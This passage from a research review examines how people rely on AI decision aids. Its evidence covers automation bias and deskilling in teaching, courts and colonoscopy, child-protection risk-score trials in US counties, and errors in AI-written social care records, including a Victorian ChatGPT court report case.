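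Without AI, the tutors got 70% correct and the public got 71%. When the AI gave its verdict without an explanation, the tutors still scored 70% and the public rose to 74%. Both groups would have scored 80% by copying the AI. The gap between the groups in this version could have been due to chance, but across all versions combined the public did significantly better.

The tutors were more sceptical than the public and accepted fewer of the AI's mistakes, 66% against 76%. But they also made more mistakes of their own when the AI was right. The averages imply that tutors gave wrong answers in about 21% of those cases, and the public in about 13%. In a set of 20, the tutors' extra scepticism therefore prevented about 0.4 mistakes and caused about 1.2.

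Whether scepticism pays depends on how often the AI is wrong. If e is its error rate, being more sceptical improves accuracy only when

e × (extra wrong advice rejected) > (1 − e) × (extra right advice rejected).

With the tutors' figures, 9.5 and about 7 percentage points, the AI would have to be wrong more than roughly 43% of the time for their attitude to do more good than harm, and a school would be unwise to buy software that inaccurate. The figures are rough, and these "experts" were young (22 on average) and no better at the task than the public, so the study is weak evidence about teachers with twenty years in the classroom. In Beck and colleagues' emissions task, by contrast, people who distrusted AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall. They could check each figure against a table in the report, which makes it much easier to know which ones to doubt.

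Judges seem to resist advice even more. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research on courts, mostly American, that give judges a risk score to help them decide on bail, sentencing or parole. It found many overrides and no sign of over-reliance. In the first randomised field trial, judges who saw a tool's recommendations followed them 70% of the time, but their rates of false positives and false negatives did not differ significantly from those of judges without the tool. In Virginia, the scores' influence on sentencing fell over the years, the opposite of what we would expect if judges were becoming complacent.

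Some of the overrides were good. A study of 62 judges found that a minority did better than the algorithm. These judges were less likely to release people when a case had aggravating circumstances or involved violence against an adult. Judges who did worse tended to jail people with out-of-state addresses, although an address is a poor predictor of whether someone will misbehave before trial. The better judges were responding to facts that really changed the prediction, like the broken leg that keeps Meehl's professor from his usual trip to the cinema. Child protection workers also override their risk scores, for similarly varied reasons.

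Judges' frequent overrides show that they don't follow a score blindly, but not that they are good at catching its errors. The researchers in the Greek experiment knew the fair mark, whereas in court nobody finds out whether a person in jail would have reoffended if released. Judges also have more independence, and a stronger professional sense that the decision belongs to them, than a newly qualified social worker whose manager will ask why she closed a high-scoring case.

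The same person can rely on AI too much in some cases and too little in others. The tutors in Chen's study accepted two thirds of the AI's mistakes, but were also wrong in a fifth of the cases where it was right. A headteacher who tells such staff to trust the software less may only replace one kind of mistake with the other, because the staff still need a way to tell good advice from bad.

### What warnings and training achieve

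The easiest remedy is to tell people that the software makes mistakes. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments that tested this. Participants had to diagnose an invented disease by judging whether a tissue sample contained more dark cells or more light ones. Most could do this well without help. A simulated AI advised them on 60 samples and was wrong about 10, which all had the same mix of dark and light cells.

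In the first experiment, with 175 students, those who read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong misjudged 13% of the samples on which it erred. Students who read that 80% of its recommendations were correct misjudged 20%, and those who read neither statement misjudged 29%. Only the difference between the students who read the 20% statement and those who read neither was significant, and only in the second half of the task, when the uninformed students had begun to follow the AI more. These students followed its mistakes even though they knew roughly how often it was wrong. When asked afterwards, they guessed 22% on average, close to the true 17%.

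The second experiment used a general warning that AI can be biased and make errors. Among 198 adults, those who saw the warning misjudged about 17% of the samples on which the AI erred, while those who didn't see it misjudged about 30%. The third experiment added a group who worked without AI, and the warned participants still made more errors than that group. A warning of a sentence or two therefore removed much of the harm, but not all of it. In the first experiment, the warning also left the students' performance on the other samples unchanged, so it had not made them suspicious of everything.

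These results are more hopeful than the older research. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in 2010 that neither training nor instructions could prevent automation bias. The difference may be partly due to the task. Anyone can see which colour predominates in a sample, so a participant who decides to look can correct the AI. A warning gives a teacher a reason to reread an essay, but it doesn't help her decide whether the essay is worth 14 or 17. The participants also worked for only about fifteen minutes, whereas teachers who see the same warning all year may stop noticing it by the spring term.

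There is less evidence for longer training than its popularity suggests. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 doctors who had all completed 20 hours of training in AI. Half then received advice from a language model, with serious errors planted in three of the six cases. They reasoned less accurately than the other half, whose advice had no planted errors. The training evidently did not fully protect them. It may still have helped, but the trial had no untrained doctors to compare them with.

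Explaining an AI's verdict can make people more likely to accept its errors. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, tutors followed more of the AI's wrong verdicts when it gave written reasons, and they were no more accurate overall. They also took longer, spending about 10 seconds on each item with written reasons and 6 with the verdict alone. A fluent paragraph on why an essay deserves a mark of 14 can persuade a teacher even when the mark is wrong.

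On this evidence, a supplier who responds to Article 14 of the AI Act with an on-screen warning may reduce automation bias but won't remove it. A school that wants to reduce it further will probably have to change the review task.

### What long use does to skill

A reviewer can catch errors only while she can still do the work. The best evidence on the loss of skill Williamson warned of comes from colonoscopy, where doctors look for bowel growths that may turn into cancer. AI systems now draw a box round suspected growths on the doctor's screen.

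In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish centres that had introduced such a system. As Sánchez reports, they looked only at procedures that doctors performed without AI, and compared the three months before its introduction with the three months after. The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of the 795 procedures before and 22.4% of the 648 after. If the AI caused that fall, it made the doctors about a fifth less likely to find adenomas without it.

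AI may not have weakened the doctors' skill. The researchers did not assign doctors or patients at random, so a change in the mix of patients or the season could explain some of the difference. Three months is also a short period of use. The doctors were still using AI for some patients and not for others, so they may have kept their skill but become less watchful, half expecting a box to appear. That would be complacency carrying over into work done without the software.

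A Norwegian trial gives some support to this reading. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures, first without AI, then with it, and then after its removal. The researchers counted the procedures in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres. Among the less experienced doctors, the share rose from 32% to 40% with AI, then fell to 36% after its removal. Once the researchers allowed for which doctor had performed each procedure, the odds of finding such a growth were almost the same at the end as at the start. Among experienced doctors, the share was 28% before AI, 27% with it and 27% after its removal. Six of the 13 doctors did worse at the end than at the start, five did better and two stayed about the same.

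Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish team tested doctors while AI was part of their working week, whereas their own study tested doctors after they had stopped using it, so any loss may fade once people work unaided again. They can't rule out a modest lasting loss, and three of the less experienced doctors in their study performed 25 or fewer procedures in the final stage. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI held steady after a clinic introduced it, although doctors' growing experience could have masked a decline.

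The Polish comparison is the more relevant one for schools and councils, because they expect to keep using the software. A history teacher who marks most essays with AI and a few without it is in a similar position to the Polish doctors, and she might mark those few less well.

Beginners are a separate concern because they may never acquire the skills that experienced colleagues risk losing. Here too the colonoscopy evidence is mildly encouraging. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reported that doctors who had trained with AI did better in their later procedures than those who had trained conventionally, though the study compared only six doctors. The software marks a possible growth with a box, so a trainee can look inside it at once and learn what a growth looks like. A trainee social worker who receives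 a finished assessment sees only the conclusion. Unless she goes back to the family or the recording, she won't learn what the software left out or how to notice such omissions.

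## Risk scores in child protection

Child protection workers in several American counties have used risk scores on real reports since 2016, and researchers have traced what happened to some of the children afterwards. This gives child protection its own evidence of how social workers treat risk scores, which studies of doctors and teachers can only suggest.

### From a phone call to a decision

A teacher rings a child protection hotline in Colorado because a nine-year-old girl has come to school with a fresh burn on her arm and won't say how she got it. *Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes how one county there handles such reports. A hotline worker writes down the teacher's account. Unless the case is an emergency, a team of about six social workers discusses it the next weekday morning. They read the account aloud, and one looks up the family's earlier reports and any criminal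 records while another takes notes. The supervisor then usually opens the risk tool, which shows a score from 1 to 20 for every child on the report and displays the highest most prominently. The team talks until everyone agrees whether to investigate. The county investigates about 30% of reports, compared with about half nationally, and the families it doesn't investigate often never learn that anyone reported them.

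The score ranks children by their predicted chance of removal into foster care within two years. The model behind it uses several hundred facts from public records, but most of its predictive power comes from the household's past contact with child protection. For a pair of children of whom the authorities later removed only one, the model gives the removed child the higher score about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

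The scale is easy to misread because it shows a child's rank, not the probability of removal. A score of 15 corresponds to a 14% chance and a score of 20 to a 48% chance, so the chance of removal rises far more over the last five points than over the first fifteen. Even at 20, a child is slightly more likely to stay at home than to enter care. The tool displays these percentages in a corner of the screen, but the teams seem to have discussed only the score.

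Nothing the teacher said about the burn affects the score, because the text of new reports never reaches the state servers that calculate it. The county also wanted workers to remember that only they had some of the information. The law settles some cases in which the score and the allegation suggest different decisions. In Colorado, the agency must investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the family has no history. If a new report describes nothing that the law counts as abuse or neglect, the agency should not investigate, even if the family has a long history.

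Removing a child does not prove that the child was in danger, so Grimon and Mills also checked the score against hospital records that the tool's developers had never seen. Among children whose scores the teams could not see, those with higher scores later had more hospital visits of the kind doctors associate with maltreatment. The score therefore gives some information about danger to children, as well as about the agency's habits.

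### The Colorado trial

Between November 2020 and March 2022, the county randomly chose which families' scores its teams could see. The trial covered 4,681 children named in 2,832 reports. Teams did not have to use the score, but they wrote it down for at least 73% of the children whose scores they could see. Grimon and Mills counted the children's hospital visits across the state, starting 30 days after the report because an investigation can itself lead to a doctor's visit.

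In the 2026 version of their paper, injury-related hospital visits were 21% lower among children whose scores the teams could see. The figures imply roughly 13 visits per 100 children instead of 16. If the tool had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 7% of the time (p = 0.068), so the result narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold. The researchers' preferred measure, an index of six kinds of hospital visit, was 0.05 standard deviations lower, which narrowly meets the threshold (p = 0.046). They had chosen the six kinds in advance, but not the method of combining them.

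The teams achieved this without investigating more families. The tool also made no clear difference to how many children entered foster care or how often people reported the same child again. Most of the benefit seems to have gone to children in the worst situations. The share of children in the top 1% of the harm index fell by about 60%, although the researchers had not planned that comparison before the trial.

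The January 2025 version reported a 29% fall in injuries. That figure matches an analysis of 3,431 children, while the lower figure of 21% uses all 4,681. An earlier draft also found that teams with the tool became slightly less likely to investigate high-scoring children. This result disappeared when the researchers excluded 544 children whose cases had gone to overflow groups that never opened the tool. They also withdrew a highly significant finding that health gaps between groups of children had narrowed, which had come from a software error. The researchers deserve credit for correcting these results openly, but the 21% figure is still a promising estimate from one county rather than a settled effect.

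The tool's developers, Rhema Vaithianathan and colleagues at the Centre for Social Data Analytics in New Zealand, had a part in the trial. The trial was part of a research programme that Vaithianathan leads with Emily Putnam-Hornstein, and the centre supplied the scores and the record of which families were in which group. However, Grimon and Mills work elsewhere, registered their plan in advance and had funding from Princeton University. The choice of outcome is also reassuring, because neither the developers nor the child protection agency decides when a hospital records an injury.

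### Better choices without obeying the score

The teams investigated about the same share of children at every score, whether or not they could see the score. Investigating more of the high-scoring children therefore does not explain how the teams helped children. In the terms of the same-score test, their decisions to investigate depended on something other than the score.

Seeing a score changed which children the teams chose to investigate. When a team had seen a score, the children it chose not to investigate later had fewer worrying hospital visits. Investigators also found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, compared with 6% when the team had no score. Investigators did not normally see the score, so the difference probably comes from which families the teams chose, not from closer examination.

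Grimon and Mills examined the teams' notes to find out why the score helped teams even though they didn't follow it. Teams with the tool were about 4 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and more likely by a similar amount to use words such as "new" and "prior", which distinguish the current report from the family's past. The benefits were concentrated in difficult cases, such as those where the notes contained question marks or words like "unclear". The researchers suggest that the score saved workers the effort of piecing together a long history, which left them more attention for what the caller had said.

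This is plausible, but counting words in notes is a crude measure of what people were thinking. Grimon and Mills also can't rule out that seeing any number would have reminded workers to consider the family's history. If their explanation is right, the tool worked partly because it left workers to assess the allegation. In their newer review, Vaccaro and colleagues similarly found better results when people and AI handled separate parts of a task. Giving the tool more data might make its scores more accurate but the team's decisions worse, if workers no longer felt responsible for assessing the caller's account.

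The setting may also have helped. The county is richer than average and mostly white. Six people who have to agree may also be harder to sway than one manager deciding alone, but the study had no individual decision-makers to compare with the teams.

### What the score would have done alone

The trial compared teams that had the score with teams that did not, but complementarity also depends on how well the score would have done by itself. The trial could not test this directly because the law does not allow the county to investigate based on a score. Grimon and Mills instead estimated it from the families whose scores the teams had not seen.

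They imagined a rule that selects the 30% of children with the highest scores for investigation, the same share that the teams selected. Since the teams' choices hardly depended on the score, the rule and the teams would have selected the same children about as often as chance predicts. For 100 children, the result would be roughly as follows:

| | Rule would investigate | Rule would not investigate |
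|---|---|---|
| Team investigated | 9 children, outcome known | 21 children, outcome assumed |
| Team did not investigate | 21 children, outcome assumed | 49 children, outcome known |

For about 42 children in 100, then, the answer depends on an assumption about something that never happened. For those whom only the team investigated, Grimon and Mills assumed that they would have been no worse off without an investigation. This favours the rule, because it treats the team's extra visits as useless. For those whom only the rule would have investigated, they subtracted a supposed benefit from the harm that the children actually suffered:

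assumed harm = the larger of (observed harm − benefit of investigation) and the lowest possible harm.

Nobody knows how much an investigation reduces harm, so the comparison used a range of values. Teams with the score did slightly better than this generous estimate of the rule when the assumed reduction was one standard deviation or less, and about equally well when it was larger. One standard deviation is about twice the difference in harm between children who entered foster care and those who did not.

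Giving the rule every advantage is a sensible way to handle missing evidence, and it makes the result more persuasive. But the difference was too imprecise to distinguish from zero, so the claim in the January 2025 abstract that the estimates "confirm" complementarity is too strong. The estimates give a county no reason to hand its screening decisions to this score, but they don't show that people and the score together do better than the score alone. The score also ignores the allegation. A system that could use the teacher's account of the burn would be harder to outperform, and the trial doesn't show how well it would do.

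The researchers also asked whether the county should require an investigation above some score. Among children with a score of 20 whom the teams did not investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when the team had not seen the score, but only 0.1 above average when it had. A mandatory threshold might have helped teams without the tool, but teams with it were already finding most of the children a threshold would have caught. This comparison is also uncertain (p = 0.070). And later harm is a poor guide to what another visit would have prevented, since the agency had already investigated 30% of the highest-scoring children in the year before the report.

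### Smaller effects in other counties

Haim and Vaithianathan studied another large western county, which introduced a similar tool in December 2021. Because of a technical limitation, teams could see the score in morning sessions but not in afternoon ones. The study used about 130,000 records from 2020 to 2023, with one record for each child on each report. Haim and Vaithianathan conclude that the tool made teams somewhat less likely to investigate low-risk reports, and more likely to choose the gentler of the county's two types of investigation when they did investigate. They found no such change for high-risk reports. The effects were small, and they faded even as recorded use of the tool increased.

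This evidence is weaker than the trial's. After the tool arrived, morning teams investigated 48% of reports and afternoon teams 37%, although the average score was the same. The sessions also received different kinds of report, so the tool is only one possible reason for the gap. The gap may have existed before December 2021, but the county's timestamps were too unreliable to separate the earlier morning and afternoon sessions. The paper still presents a before-and-after comparison of the two sessions, although according to its limitations section the timestamps made this impossible. Its main estimates use only 6,845 of the records.

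Vaithianathan is also more closely involved here than in Colorado, because she is an author of the study as well as a developer of these tools. The finding that the effects were small and faded is more credible because a developer would hope for larger, lasting ones. The paper's claim that a policy based on the score would have outperformed the workers calls for more caution, because it measures performance by how well each predicts removal. The developers trained the model to predict removal, but this was only part of what the workers were trying to judge.

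The tool shows very high scores in red and high scores in orange. A smaller finding of the study is that teams investigated more often just above the line between these colours than just below it, although the children on either side had almost the same predicted risk. Of the other three colour boundaries, the lowest had the opposite effect and the other two had none. The county had deliberately not told teams what to do in each category, but a designer's choice of where red begins seems to have influenced them anyway.

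Recordings of team meetings help explain the faded effects. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) transcribed 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, soon after the county introduced a tool from the same developers. None of the researchers had helped to build it. The meetings covered 207 reports, and teams could see the score for only some of them. Workers paid attention to very high and very low scores and mostly disregarded those in the middle. When a score conflicted with their own view, they tended to explain it away by saying that the algorithm put too much weight on the past or lacked context. A high score changed their decision in only two cases.

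Eiermann and colleagues found no principled resistance to the tool. The workers' explanations were also partly correct, because the score depends heavily on the past and omits the new allegation. But the same explanations could excuse the habit Meehl warned about, of treating too many ordinary cases as exceptions. We can't tell from the transcripts which it was, because they don't record how the children fared.

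*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised trial in Northampton County, Pennsylvania, with 4,752 referrals over 14 months, in which supervisors used a risk score to help decide which cases needed closer scrutiny. With the score, more of the highest-risk children entered foster care or received services, and little changed for the rest. People later made fewer reports of maltreatment, and the researchers found no evidence that racial disparities widened. The drop in reports probably means that some children were safer, but it may also partly reflect that children in foster care no longer live with the parents whom a neighbour might have reported.

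Two randomised trials have therefore found benefits, apparently arising in different ways. In Colorado, teams used the score but their decisions did not move closer to it, while in Northampton, supervisors did more for the children it ranked highest. A council that bought a similar tool could not assume that its own staff would respond in either way.

### Allegheny County's high-score rule

Much of the earlier research comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh and introduced its Family Screening Tool in August 2016. The first version combined two predictions, that someone would report the child again and that the child would enter foster care. The county began using a revised model in December 2018, according to its Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019). Later versions predicted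 only entry into foster care, because a high chance of another report could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect, according to the department's *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024).

In the first version, some facts about families reached the model incorrectly, often as zeros, so workers saw scores that were too low or too high. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores that workers should have seen and compared them with the workers' decisions on 11,802 reports.

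Workers often made the decision that the correct score would have supported. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the cases that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. The results of these investigations tended to support their decisions. The county opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose score was too low, and for 15% of the rest. Workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high, except at the very top of the scale.

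These results look much better than those of the Greek teachers, who gave the wrong mark even with the right answers in front of them. But the workers may not have noticed that anything was wrong with the scores. They could see the family's correct records in a separate system, and they had learned to judge cases before the tool existed. Someone who read the records and gave the score little weight would have produced much the same pattern. The workers did give the score some weight, though. After the tool arrived, the county still investigated about 45% of reports, but it chose more high-scoring families and fewer low-scoring ones. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether staff who had never worked without a score would do as well.

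Allegheny also had a rule for the highest scores. If any child on the report scored at least 18 for removal, the screen labelled the case a "mandatory screen-in", and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close it. Even so, workers investigated only 66% of the cases with this label. Among cases that would have qualified on a correct score, the investigation rate rose from 58% before the tool to 71% afterwards. The rule thus influenced workers' decisions but did not determine them. It also influenced decisions when the label was wrong, and workers investigated 57% of the families who received it by mistake.

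Interviews with Allegheny's workers suggest why they departed from the score so often. Anna Kawakami and colleagues reported in 2022 that workers relied on it more or less depending on what they knew about the family and what they thought the tool could do. They also knew that it predicted outcomes years away, while they were trying to judge whether a child was safe now. Pressure from the organisation also affected how they used the score. An override can therefore show that a worker has spotted a mistake, or only that she was judging immediate safety rather than long-term risk.

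Some supporters of risk scores want firmer rules. Child Welfare Monitor's *A potentially lifesaving algorithm in Allegheny County, PA*, an advocate's blog post, proposes a score above which an agency would have to open a case after investigating, but would not have to remove the child. Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that teams investigate every high-scoring report unless they give reasons not to. They see a dilemma between keeping a tool voluntary and making it effective, since it may have no effect without a rule behind it.

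The Colorado trial is a counterexample to the first half of that dilemma, since voluntary use apparently reduced injuries. A presumption would still have one clear advantage, because written reasons would let the agency check later whether its overrides were good. But because workers would have to justify only their decisions not to investigate, they would investigate more families who don't need it.

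### Race, poverty and surveillance

Critics mainly object that risk scores make the authorities watch poor families even more closely. Virginia Eubanks made the best-known version of this argument in her 2018 book *Automating Inequality*, which examined Allegheny's tool. Public agencies hold many records on families who use public services, and few on families who can pay for a private therapist or drug clinic.

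Suppose two mothers drink too much and care for their children equally well. One depends on a public clinic and a housing office, whose staff report her four times in three years. The other pays for private treatment, and nobody reports her. When a teacher later reports both families for the same reason, the first mother's children get the higher score because of the earlier reports. If that score leads to an investigation, the new record may raise their next score further. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that the same thing can happen to a family that asked for help. An investigation can also be frightening and stigmatising, even when it finds nothing.

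In *Rewriting the Algorithm*, Mandel and Reymundo Mandel, who promote a rival approach to assessing families, argue that predictive risk tools seem neutral and efficient but promise far more than they deliver. California abandoned plans for a risk tool partly because of worries about racial equity. Federal officials have been more favourable. FREOPP, an American think tank that supports predictive tools, cites a 2026 brief from the federal Administration for Children and Families on the opportunities these tools offer. FREOPP itself argues that warning signs such as old reports and emergency room visits may each look minor, and that agencies miss children in danger because nobody puts the signs together in time.

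Supporters can also reply that workers read the same records without a tool. In Colorado, the teams already had access to nearly everything the model used, so the family's history would still be part of the discussion without the score. The critics' two mothers would still look different to a worker who saw four earlier reports for one and none for the other. The fair comparison is therefore between decisions made with the score and decisions made without it. In the Colorado trial, the number of investigations did not rise.

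Studies of race and Allegheny's algorithm have compared workers using it with the algorithm alone, and decisions made before and after it was introduced. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues estimated in 2022 that the algorithm alone would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the investigation rates of Black and white children, and that workers using it reduced the gap to 9. Haim and Vaithianathan cite a 2023 study, co-written by Vaithianathan, which found that racial disparities narrowed after the tool arrived, which suggests that it helped workers treat families more equally. Both findings can be true if workers with the score treat families more equally than the workers or the algorithm would alone. De-Arteaga and colleagues, who looked at the tool's first 17 months, found little change in racial disparities in either direction.

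The Colorado results weakly support the more hopeful account. Without the tool, teams were about 20 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children than other children with the same score. With it, they investigated low-scoring Black children at about the same rate as other low-scoring children. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and the reduction in this gap across all scores could have been due to chance.

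The critics have more support on poverty. Grimon and Mills estimated that a rule based on the score alone would have investigated more low-income and Hispanic children than the teams did, without any sign of a greater reduction in harm. This estimate needs fewer assumptions than the one about children's health, because it requires only the scores and the families' characteristics. Haim and Vaithianathan also cite research on 121 American counties, which found that predictive tools narrowed racial gaps but may have increased interventions in poorer families. Those counties used the tools after the decision to investigate, so the finding may not apply to screening.

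High scores predict injuries in hospital records as well as official attention, which answers part of the critics' case. But those records don't measure the harm an unnecessary investigation does to a family. In the county Haim and Vaithianathan studied, the authorities removed 0.36% of children from their homes within 75 days when the team had used the tool and 0.13% when it had not. The tool may not have caused the difference, because teams chose when to use it. Some of the extra removals may have protected children, but nobody followed the families to find out.

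The surveillance objection is therefore stronger against a mandatory threshold than against a score that teams may disregard. In Colorado, workers who could disregard the score investigated fewer poor families than the score alone would have selected. An automatic rule would remove that discretion for the families with the longest records, who are often those who have depended most on public services.

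## AI-written records and assessments

Colorado's screening teams could disregard a risk score because they also had a hotline worker's written account of the call. If software had written that account and left out the burn, the teams would have had nothing to check the score against. A tool that only writes records makes no recommendations, but it chooses the facts that later readers rely on, their order and the wording.

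People who use these tools often describe them more modestly. In CELCIS's webinar *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, Stephen Morgan, who runs social work services in Dumfries and Galloway in Scotland, called his council's tool "a Dictaphone and a typist". He said that staff do not ask it to analyse anything and must edit every note. But he also praised it for producing a list of actions after a supervision meeting, which involves picking out the remarks that amount to an agreed action, and a typist does not do that. Durham University's *Ambient scribes as narrative technologies*, on similar tools in medicine, compares them to another clinician in the room rather than a stenographer. Morgan's comparison suits a word-for-word transcript fairly well, but a summary or a draft assessment much less.

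### From a home visit to a court report

Suppose the social worker visits the boy who comes to school hungry, and records the conversation. His mother says, "Some mornings I can't get up, but my sister comes round and gives him breakfast." The AI summary reads, "Mother reports that she cannot get up some mornings." The social worker has three other visits to write up and leaves the sentence in, because it is true. Six months later, a court report drafted from the file states that the mother's low mood prevents her from meeting the boy's basic needs. The report does not mention the aunt, who might have been able to look after him.

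Errors can enter at every stage, and different people are in a position to notice them.

| Stage | What can go wrong | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | It misses anything silent, such as an empty fridge | The social worker, if she makes her own note |
| Transcript | Wrong or invented words, or words given to the wrong speaker | Anyone who compares it with the recording |
| Summary | It leaves out the aunt, or adds a remark nobody made | The social worker, or the mother if she sees it |
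| Edited record | The social worker misses an error or adds her own | The mother; a manager, if something looks odd |
| Court report | The draft turns a remark into a firm conclusion | The mother and her lawyer, or anyone who returns to the earlier records |

At each stage, more people rely on the account and fewer of them can check it. A manager who reads the edited record may spot a contradiction, but she cannot know that the mother mentioned a sister. If the council has deleted the recording by then, the only remaining evidence is what the two women remember.

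NYU warns its researchers that transcription tools can add text that was never in the audio. It cites a 2024 study by Allison Koenecke and colleagues, which tested Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition software. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said, and nearly two fifths of these inventions were harmful, for example because they introduced violence. These inventions were more common when speakers paused for longer, which is worrying for interviews with frightened children. Newer tools are considerably more accurate, but Research in Practice's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in case recording* (2025) notes that they still work best in a few widely spoken languages and work poorly with strong accents.

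Even rare errors accumulate over a long case. Suppose 1 in 20 draft records leaves out something important, and the social worker restores it half the time. Then 1 in 40 finished records has a gap, and a court report based on 12 visits has about a 26% chance of drawing on at least one such record (1 − 0.975¹²).

Some distortions can be detected only by comparing many records. In 2025, Sam Rickman of the London School of Economics took a council's case notes on 617 older people, made a second, otherwise identical version of each with the person's gender swapped, and had language models summarise both. Google's Gemma used words such as "disabled" and "complex" more often about men, while Meta's Llama 3 showed no such difference. A social worker who read one of Gemma's summaries of a woman's needs might find every sentence accurate and be unable to tell that the summaries tended to understate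 women's needs.

Social workers' own notes also have gaps. A tired worker may have forgotten the aunt by the time she gets back to her desk, and a recording would at least let her check.

### What social workers told the Ada Lovelace Institute

The Ada Lovelace Institute's interviews are the fullest account so far of how social workers use these tools. CASCAIDr (2026), a legal advice organisation for people who need social care, reports that the interviews ran from spring to autumn 2025 in English and Scottish councils. Oliver Bruff, one of the institute's researchers, told the CELCIS webinar that most of the 39 interviews were with social workers in adult or children's services who had used the tools. The team also spoke to managers who buy and evaluate the tools, and to technical experts, then sorted the responses into themes.

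Most of the social workers were enthusiastic. Some said they had halved the time they spent on documents, while others occasionally saved two or three minutes. Several said they were working roughly normal hours for the first time in years. They also felt more present in meetings because they no longer had to type, and some neurodivergent staff found the job more manageable. One social worker used the saved time to message children about everyday things, such as how school had gone.

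Social workers also described serious mistakes. Parker (2026), an associate director at the institute, reports in *Scribe and prejudice?* errors ranging from "gibberish" around names to false reports of suicidal thoughts. If a record wrongly states that a mother has thought about killing herself, the next social worker may treat her as a danger to her son and take her denial as concealment. Parker describes these as errors that social workers caught, but CARE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from a Christian campaign group, says that some appeared in official records. The difference matters because interviews can reveal only the mistakes that somebody noticed.

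Some social workers spent a few minutes checking a transcript or summary, and others spent hours. Some of this variation is probably sensible, since a team meeting needs less care than an interview with a child. But the institute found that it was unclear how much checking was enough, even though councils expected social workers to take full responsibility for whatever they signed.

The study is based on a small set of interviews, so it can't establish an error rate or show whether records have improved. Because it concentrated on people with experience of the tools, it may underrepresent those who tried one and gave up, or refused to start. Parker accepts that a carefully used tool might produce records at least as good as a stretched social worker's own. But she complains that councils have little independent evidence on this, and none that lets them compare the accuracy or bias of different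 products. Even so, 85 local authorities were using the same transcription tool in 2025.

### A court report written with ChatGPT

In a case in the Australian state of Victoria, an error got past both a child protection worker and her manager. The Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner's *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024) concerns a young child whose parents faced charges for sexual offences, though not against the child. The Children's Court had already removed the child under temporary orders. In about September 2023, the worker used ChatGPT to help write the report that would inform the court's longer-term decision.

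The report stated that the father had used one of the child's dolls for sexual purposes. It later listed the same doll among the family's strengths, as evidence that the parents provided "age-appropriate toys". A reader could have spotted the contradiction from the report alone, but the worker, who claimed to have checked and modified ChatGPT's text, missed it, as did the team manager who signed off the report. About a week after the report went to the court, on the day of a hearing, a lawyer for the department noticed its strange language and weak risk assessment. The department withdrew and replaced the report, and the error did not change the outcome for the child.

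The department then reviewed 796 cases that the worker's unit had handled over a year and found signs of possible ChatGPT use in 100 of them. The signs included American spellings, elaborate vocabulary and unusually glowing descriptions of parents. But the unit also had broader problems with the quality of its work, and reviewers could not always tell whether software or a person had written a bad passage, and sometimes disagreed with each other. In the other cases, the possible ChatGPT use did not appear to have had the same potential effect on the assessment of risk.

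Readers today would have fewer such clues because newer models write more naturally, and ordinary quality control may remove the rest. Morgan told the CELCIS webinar that his managers make sure records are personal to the family and don't look as though AI produced them. Making records personal is a good aim, but removing signs of AI could make errors harder to find, since the odd style was part of what made the lawyer in Victoria suspicious.

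The regulator found that the department had seriously breached two privacy principles. It had not taken reasonable steps to keep personal information accurate, or to stop staff from disclosing it to OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. The worker denied entering names, but the regulator concluded that the worker probably had. Nearly 900 of the department's roughly 7,000 employees had opened the ChatGPT website in the second half of 2023. Ten replied when the department emailed them to ask what they used such tools for.

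In September 2024, the regulator ordered the department to ban child protection staff from using public AI writing tools. The department also had to block 15 named products, along with Microsoft's office assistant, until 5 November 2026. The regulator thought the risks were too great to manage through guidance alone, but would reconsider if the tools or the department's controls improved. The department accepted the breaches but called the case an isolated incident.

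The complaint about accuracy applies even to English councils that buy approved tools with proper data protection and never paste case notes into a public chatbot, although these precautions answer much of the privacy complaint. The Victorian department itself acknowledged that even secure, approved tools pose a significant risk if staff check their output too little.

### Whether writing is part of thinking

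Social workers tend to welcome AI for paperwork but reject it for decisions. All the UK social workers interviewed by Wassall, Ashurst and colleagues (2024) were averse to algorithms that make or steer decisions, but they were strongly interested in tools that would reduce administration. These views are compatible only if paperwork can be separated from judgement.

There are good reasons to doubt that they are. To write an assessment of the hungry boy, the social worker has to put events in order. She may then notice that the aunt stopped visiting in March, the month before the school first became concerned. She also has to choose between neglect, illness and lost benefits as the main explanation, and say how sure she is. If she edits a finished draft, the order of events, the explanation and the degree of certainty are already there. She can still disagree with the draft, but she starts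 from its explanation, much as the Greek teachers started from a mark of 5.

Experiments in schools give some support to the idea that writing does more than record thoughts people already have. In 2020, Steve Graham and colleagues combined 56 studies in which pupils wrote about what they were learning in science, social studies or mathematics. Writing improved their learning by about 0.3 standard deviations, which is a modest benefit. Professionals assessing a family are doing a very different task, so this evidence applies to them only indirectly.

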